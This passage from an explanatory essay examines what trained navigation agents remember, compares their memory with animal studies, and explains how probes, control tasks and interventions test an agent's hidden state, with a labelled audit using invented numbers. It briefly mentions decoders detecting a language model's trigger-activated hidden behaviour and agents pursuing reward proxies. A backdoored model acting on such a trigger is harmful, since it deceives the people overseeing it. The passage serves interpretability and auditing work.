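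In parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, activity patterns for the four rooms roughly kept the layout of a square. In the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, the square was squashed. The patterns for the north and south rooms became more alike when the rewards shared a column, and those for the east and west rooms became more alike when the rewards shared a row. The effect was absent before people reached the first boulder, when they could not yet know where to go.

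The researchers explain the squashing with a model in which simulated place cells respond to a mixture of where the person is and where the rewards are. A simplified version shows why this works. Let north be 1 and south be 0, and suppose that both rewards are in the east, so that their average position is 0.5. If the code gives equal weight to the current room and the average position of the rewards, the two eastern rooms become

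north-east: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

south-east: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25

The distance between them has halved, although the person has forgotten nothing about either room.

The squashed direction may still matter to the task. When the rewards share a column, the important choice is between east and west, and the person has to visit both north and south, which is a reason to treat those two alike. But to go from one to the other, the person still has to know which way to move. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues call the squashed direction "task-irrelevant" in one place and describe the same directions as relevant to reward in another.

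People with more compression in the hippocampus also tended to make better first choices, with a correlation of 0.43. The study included only 27 people, so the true correlation could be much lower or higher, and the compression might result from knowing the task well rather than cause better choices. The researchers also warn that the hippocampus might show a fuller layout in ordinary navigation, where goals don't change from trial to trial, and that brain scans may measure something different from single-neuron recordings. Other brain regions kept the layout in the same people at the same time, so the study shows that part of the brain changed its emphasis, not that people lost their map.

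### How trained agents compare

The blind agent has one destination per episode, whereas a wild rat has to find food, water and shelter in the same surroundings and may later need details it ignores now. In the hand-counted maze, an agent had to remember more when it might face more tasks later. By the same reasoning, an animal should remember more of its surroundings than an agent with one goal, and the rodent recordings are consistent with that.

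They don't prove it, because a laboratory mouse often has only one source of reward too, and its neurons still represent the whole track. The mouse may have evolved to handle many goals, or it may represent the rest of the track because it has to run through it. Sun and colleagues found that three of their mice could reuse what they had learned. They needed an average of 483 trials to master the first pair of wall patterns but only 147 for each new pair, and their neural responses to the rest of the corridor stayed much the same.

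The memories also last for different lengths of time. The blind agent's hidden state lasts for only one episode. In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, ten mice learned two reward locations over seven days, and by the last day their neurons had two distinct and stable patterns of activity. Such slow changes are more like updates to an agent's weights than to its hidden state, so the agent that Lin and colleagues trained in a single maze is a better comparison. When the researchers moved its reward to another corner, its place fields shifted, but it adapted in about 50 million frames, compared with about 350 million to learn the maze originally. Its new code also resembled the old one more than an untrained network's did, which suggests that it kept some of the layout.

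So most of the rodent evidence concerns the significance animals learn to attach to familiar places, whereas the blind agent's memory of its excursions fades during a single visit to a new place. The ant's home vector and the mouse's memory of the wall pattern are closer to the agent's timescale. The ant builds up its home vector over one trip, and the mouse's neural activity distinguishes between wall patterns until the mouse reaches the reward, then largely stops doing so.

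An animal's place cells sometimes fire in the sequence of a path while the animal is elsewhere. Researchers call this replay and have linked it to planning. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues mention it as one way goals might get mixed into the code for the current room. The blind agent's hidden state changes only when the agent takes a step, so the agent has no pause after an excursion to rehearse it or work out that it led nowhere. An animal's weak memory of a dead end could therefore result from what it replayed afterwards, while the blind agent's would have to result from what the network stored at the time or overwrote later.

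Replay may also help an animal recover details that seemed useless at first. In *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward*, people moved through mazes with an object in each square and later took a surprise test in which they had to put the objects back in place. Reward retroactively affected their memory for these locations, so their brains must have kept some record of the locations before the reward made them important. Tolman's rats likewise used what they had learned about a maze before it held food.

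An ant could not reconstruct its route from its home vector alone, because many different routes produce the same vector, though it might still recognise a landmark it had passed. People have several records of the same space. In the four-room experiment, one part of the brain kept the layout that another had compressed. The blind agent has only its hidden state, so it could recover a forgotten path only by exploring again.

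## What a decoder can and cannot tell about an agent's memory

If training mainly preserves information that helps an agent earn reward, the agent's hidden state will lack some information about what it has done. Someone who uses a decoder to read the agent's past from that state won't always be able to tell from the decoder's score what is missing.

### What failure and success can mean

If a decoder can't recover the agent's walk round the box room from its final hidden state, the information may be gone, or the hidden state may hold it in a form this decoder can't read. The agent may also never have stored the information because it could sense the room again when necessary, as the sighted agents could.

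In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2023) trained networks to predict camera images from recorded walks through random mazes, then trained decoders to reconstruct each maze's walls from the networks' internal states. A linear decoder did poorly, but accuracy rose as they added layers, up to four, and then levelled off. With only the linear decoder, they would have greatly underestimated how much the networks remembered.

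When a decoder succeeds, the agent may be using the information, or the information may lie idle. The decoder may also be supplying the answer from its own knowledge of typical layouts. Pasukonis and colleagues measured how far that knowledge goes:

| What the prediction was based on | Walls correct, 9 by 9 maze | Walls correct, 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| The average maze, with no information about this one | 80.8% | 78.3% |
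| The current view only | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| The best memory | 94.0% | 80.5% |

A score of 80.5% in the large maze is only about two points better than guessing the average layout.

Information that a network holds but doesn't use can be just as misleading. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives figures for the language experiment described in Belinkov's review. A decoder could tell past from present tense 78–83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though the networks had been trained only on past-tense sentences. It did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

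Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with, which had been learned earlier from other text. When the researchers started with random representations instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. A decoder can therefore find information that an agent did not learn from its current task.

### What each check rules out

The easiest check is to compare the agent with an untrained network, as Wijmans and colleagues did, which separates what training added from what any network would carry. In the small maze, a decoder for an untrained network barely beat predicting the average layout, so much of the 94% must come from training. The untrained version of the depth-camera agent did much better, matching the trained one on overlap, so the check has to be repeated for each kind of agent.

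Shuffling tests the decoder's own knowledge. The experimenter pairs each hidden state with the floor plan of a different building and trains a new decoder on the mismatched pairs. That decoder can learn only what floor plans have in common, so any advantage of the real decoder must come from the hidden states. For numerical targets, such as past positions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) expresses the advantage as

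error reduction = 1 − (error with the real targets ÷ error with shuffled targets)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the shuffled control.

Shuffling all the labels together can make a control too lenient, because a decoder may beat it using trivial information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses decoders to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states from the same position. All 50 of the main decoders still beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. For an agent's path, the equivalent is to shuffle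 only among positions of the same age and distance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the worry that a decoder has simply learned the task by itself. Their decoders had to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language network's internal states. In the control task, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The labels mean nothing, so a decoder can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

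| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three decoders are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

Control tasks can also mislead, because the decoder may not be solely responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection and reports a decoding method that scored 74% on a control task. That score would make the method the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. If the network's state clearly identifies a word, the word's label is easy to look up. A hidden state that clearly identified the agent's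 location would likewise make random labels for places easy to learn. The control matters most for an agent that stays in one maze. Wijmans and colleagues tested their decoders in new buildings, where memorised places are no help.

The results from the mazes and from the language network have opposite implications for how powerful a decoder should be, because a weak decoder misses information and a strong one may construct it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends starting with a simple decoder and being cautious if only a complex one succeeds. It also describes scoring a decoder on simplicity as well as accuracy, which measures how easily a fact can be extracted rather than just whether it can be.

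### Changing the memory and watching the agent

None of these checks shows that the agent uses what the decoder finds. For that, an experimenter has to alter the memory and see whether behaviour changes. One method erases the information. If a linear decoder reads a fact along a direction *w* in the hidden state *h*, the altered state is

*h*(new) = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

One method sets the part of the hidden state that the decoder reads to zero. If the hidden state is (3, 4) and the decoder reads only the first number, the result is (0, 4). Another method replaces that part with the corresponding part of a hidden state from a different episode, so that the agent's memory has the box room on the right instead of the left, for example.

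If erasing a fact makes the agent perform worse, the agent was probably using it, provided that the erasure didn't damage anything else. If performance doesn't change, the agent may not have been using the fact, but according to the survey, the network may also hold a second copy or have another way to reach the same decision.

In 2026, researchers intervened on an agent that plays Heist, a computer game in which it collects up to three keys (blue, then green, then red) and then a gem. The agent sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory of earlier steps, so the experiment concerns how it represents its next target, not what it remembers. A linear decoder identified that target from one of the middle layers 99% of the time.

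The researchers then put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go for any of them first. It chose the blue key 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it chose the green key 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it chose the red key 52% of the time. It still navigated competently.

The activations seem to mark places that the agent has yet to visit, rather than encode which object it is after through their level. The layer keeps a rough spatial layout of the maze, and in a second intervention the researchers set its activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent always went to the remaining arm. When they moved the objects around, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was there. The marks fade as the agent collects each object, and adding a constant probably imitated a later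 stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone.

The decoder was right about the next target, but its score could not show whether the network encodes objects or unfinished places. The second intervention is also better evidence because zero is an ordinary value for these activations, whereas adding a constant pushes the network into unusual states, where it may make decisions in a way it normally doesn't. The experiments covered one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in its training.

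At the network's last layer, the decoder identified the target no better than chance, although the agent was still on its way there. By that stage, the network had apparently converted information about the target into a choice of movement.

### Why a hidden state is a poor record of what an agent did

Suppose the blind agent knocks over a lamp in the box room. Its reward has no term for damage, and once it is back in the hall, the lamp affects neither its best route nor the reward it can expect. Training therefore gives it no incentive to remember the accident. An agent that knocked over the lamp and one that missed it could reach the kitchen with practically the same hidden state, in which case no decoder could tell them apart.

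The collision decoder of Wijmans and colleagues doesn't show otherwise, because it covered only the agent's *last* action.

Adding a penalty for damage might not help the agent remember accidents much better. The penalty would teach it to avoid lamps, and perhaps to remember where the remaining ones stand. But once the agent has been penalized for breaking a lamp, the accident affects its future reward only if something later depends on it. Otherwise, remembering the accident doesn't help the agent earn reward, even if an investigator wants to know what happened.

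The agent's memory is also likely to omit kinds of harm that the designers forgot to penalise, because the agent has no incentive to avoid or remember them. A decoder's failure to find such a harm is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Decoders can still be useful as alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment on language models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Simple linear decoders distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A decoder used this way doesn't need to show how the model uses the information. But the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if tests have shown that the decoder detects known cases.

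### What the memory suggests about the goal

If training tends to preserve information that matters for reward, then the information in an agent's memory is evidence about its training objective. Lambrechts and colleagues found that their agents' memories shifted towards relevant variables during training, which fits this pattern. An investigator who didn't know an agent's objective could look for clues to it in information that is much easier to decode from the agent's memory than from an untrained network's.

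Finding a piece of information in an agent's memory is stronger evidence of the agent's goal when the same information turns up less often in agents with other goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoder finds a suitcase's location in 90% of agents trained to fetch it and in 60% of agents trained for something else. If both kinds of agent are equally common, finding the location raises the probability that an agent was trained to fetch the suitcase from 50% to only 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the decoder found the location in only 5% of the other agents, the probability would rise to about 95%.

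A floor plan decoded from an agent's memory is poor evidence of any particular goal, because nearly every goal in a building requires getting around walls. The decoded location of one suitcase is better evidence, unless the agent receives that location as an input. Dwivedi and colleagues' point-seeking agents, for example, received the direction of their target.

The information may also reflect an earlier goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that goals learned early could persist and influence those learned later. Their evidence is about behaviour, but an agent's memory might well preserve traces of old goals too, as the word representations preserved tense.

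The objective that shaped the memory may also differ from the one the designers intended. An agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as a coin that always lay at the exit. The part of the network that chooses actions can learn a different substitute for the reward than the part that estimates value. A memory that tracks coins would then be evidence of what the agent learned to pursue, but it could mislead someone trying to infer what the agent was rewarded for.

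### A worked audit

The following audit tests whether a goal determines what an agent remembers. All of its numbers are invented.

The auditors train two blind agents with the same network in the same buildings. Some side rooms contain a suitcase, and both agents receive a signal when they touch it. The kitchen agent is rewarded only for reaching the kitchen. The suitcase agent is also rewarded for then going back to the suitcase, if it touched one on the way.

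The auditors then steer both agents along identical paths through new buildings and stop them at the kitchen. For each agent, they train a decoder to locate the place where the agent touched the suitcase or, on an excursion without a suitcase, a similar point in the side room. The decoder also locates points on the ordinary path for comparison. The auditors choose only points that the agent visited about 60 steps earlier and that are about four metres away, so neither age nor distance can explain a difference in decoding error. Matching on distance also avoids the bias against loops that affects the relative error Wijmans and colleagues used.

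| Average error in metres (invented) | Ordinary path | Excursion with suitcase | Excursion without suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled control | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Untrained network | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Kitchen agent | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Suitcase agent | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The decoding error for the kitchen agent is 1.1 metres larger on excursions than on the ordinary path. In the untrained network, the difference is only 0.4 metres, so excursions are somewhat harder to decode even without training, but training has widened the gap. The kitchen agent's error reduction relative to the shuffled control is 1 − 0.8/3.8 = 0.79 for the ordinary path and 1 − 1.9/3.9 = 0.51 for excursions.

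The second goal cuts the error on excursions with a suitcase from 1.9 to 1.1 metres. This improvement is specific to what the second goal requires, not a general effect of having a harder task, because the suitcase agent remembers excursions without a suitcase hardly any better than the kitchen agent does (last column).

Next, the auditors test whether the suitcase agent uses the location they decoded. They replace the part of its hidden state that the decoder reads with the same part from an episode in which the suitcase was in a different direction. Without the swap, the agent heads for the right room in 90 of 100 trials. With it, the agent heads for the false location in 70 of 100. A random change of the same size produces that error in only 6 of 100, so the agent evidently relies on that part of its memory.

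The auditors can test whether the kitchen agent's memory has lost information about the suitcase or holds it in a form the first decoder can't read. They can try a more powerful decoder, or give the memory to a probe agent that is rewarded for finding the suitcase. If the probe agent does better than one given an untrained network's memory, the first decoder missed information about the suitcase.

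Different results would have supported different readings:

| Result | Reading it would support |
|---|---|
| Excursions and ordinary paths are equally clear after matching | Excursions only seemed worse because of their age or distance |
| The kitchen agent's gap is no larger than the untrained network's | The network or the shape of the paths causes the gap, not training |
| Both trained agents have the same large gap | Training causes the gap, but the second goal makes no difference |
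| The suitcase agent remembers every excursion better | The harder task improved memory in general |
| A more powerful decoder closes the gap, but not for an untrained network | The memory holds the excursion in a form that the first decoder couldn't read |
| The swap changes nothing | The decoded location is idle, or the agent has another copy |

The auditors should repeat all this with several agents of each kind, because two training runs with the same goal can produce quite different memories.

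### Making memories easier to read

Designers can make an agent's memory easier to decode by adding an auxiliary training objective. Pasukonis and colleagues used the decoder's errors to train the memory as well as the decoder. With the same network design, accuracy on walls rose from 90.0% to 99.7% in small mazes and from 80.2% to 88.5% in large ones. Training the forager to predict its own position similarly made its past positions decodable.

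Adding an auxiliary objective that trains the agent to remember the layout requires the true layout during training, and it helps only with facts that the designers thought to include. It may also use up memory that the task needs. Pasukonis and colleagues compared an agent that learns to predict its observations with IMPALA, which learns from reward alone. The predicting agent found more targets in the smallest mazes (33.2 against 23.4) but far fewer in the largest (5.6 against 17.7). They speculate that IMPALA remembers for longer because it can ignore whatever the task doesn't require. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative. An auxiliary objective also makes it harder to infer the agent's goal from its memory, since the memory now contains what the designers asked for.

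An external log is simpler than a decoder. The blind agent's position and heading are four numbers per step, so at 32 bits each, a full episode of 2,000 steps takes 32 kilobytes. The log will include the box room however the agent is trained. A real robot would have to estimate its position, so its log could contain errors, and someone still has to decide in advance whether to record things like broken lamps. A log also can't show what the agent remembers or uses, but it is much better than a decoder for finding out what the agent did, and training the decoder requires such a log anyway.

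A more ambitious option is to build a memory that people can read by design. Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, give each type of object a fixed list of 571 numbers and combine it with a code for the object's place. Adding up these combinations gives a single list, *x*, for everything in view. The memory, *m*, then follows a fixed rule:

*m*(now) = *x*(now) + 0.95 × *C* × *m*(one step ago)

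The operation *C* marks everything already in memory as one step older. The designers know the codes, so they can approximately undo these operations and look up where an object was without training a decoder.

Penzkofer and colleagues tested CORA on a task in which the agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. A linear decoder identified the target from CORA's final memory 98.8% of the time. For agents with Mamba2, a recent type of recurrent network, it was right 79.3% of the time. Always guessing the more common object would have been right 51.6% of the time.

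The comparison doesn't isolate how readable the memory is, because the Mamba2 agents were also worse at the task, with an average return of 76.0% against CORA's 95.7%. Some of them may not have learned to remember the object. The decoder also read the memory at the end of the episode, when a successful agent has just reached the matching object and may still have it in view.

Reading CORA's memory directly, without a trained decoder, gave an average accuracy of 78.5% per grid cell. This accuracy is measured against the agent's current view, so it reflects how clearly the memory shows that view rather than how much of the past someone could recover. Most errors come from traces of older observations. An observation's weight falls to 0.95³² ≈ 0.19 after 32 steps and to about 0.006 after 100, so a long excursion would soon be hard to make out.

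Although CORA is readable, it is smaller and faster than an agent with a transformer memory. It has about 297,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.6 million, and ran 1.3 times as fast. Its main limitation is generality, since it needs observations that arrive as a grid of known objects, and the researchers tested it only on three simple grid-world tasks.

CORA's memory itself has no trainable parts, so training on reward can't make it drop the box room and keep the hall. Everything in it fades at the same rate. This makes it a less biased record of what the agent recently saw, but its contents reveal little about the agent's goal. An investigator would have to look for the goal in the layers that read the memory, and would still need interventions to find out which parts of the memory those layers use.
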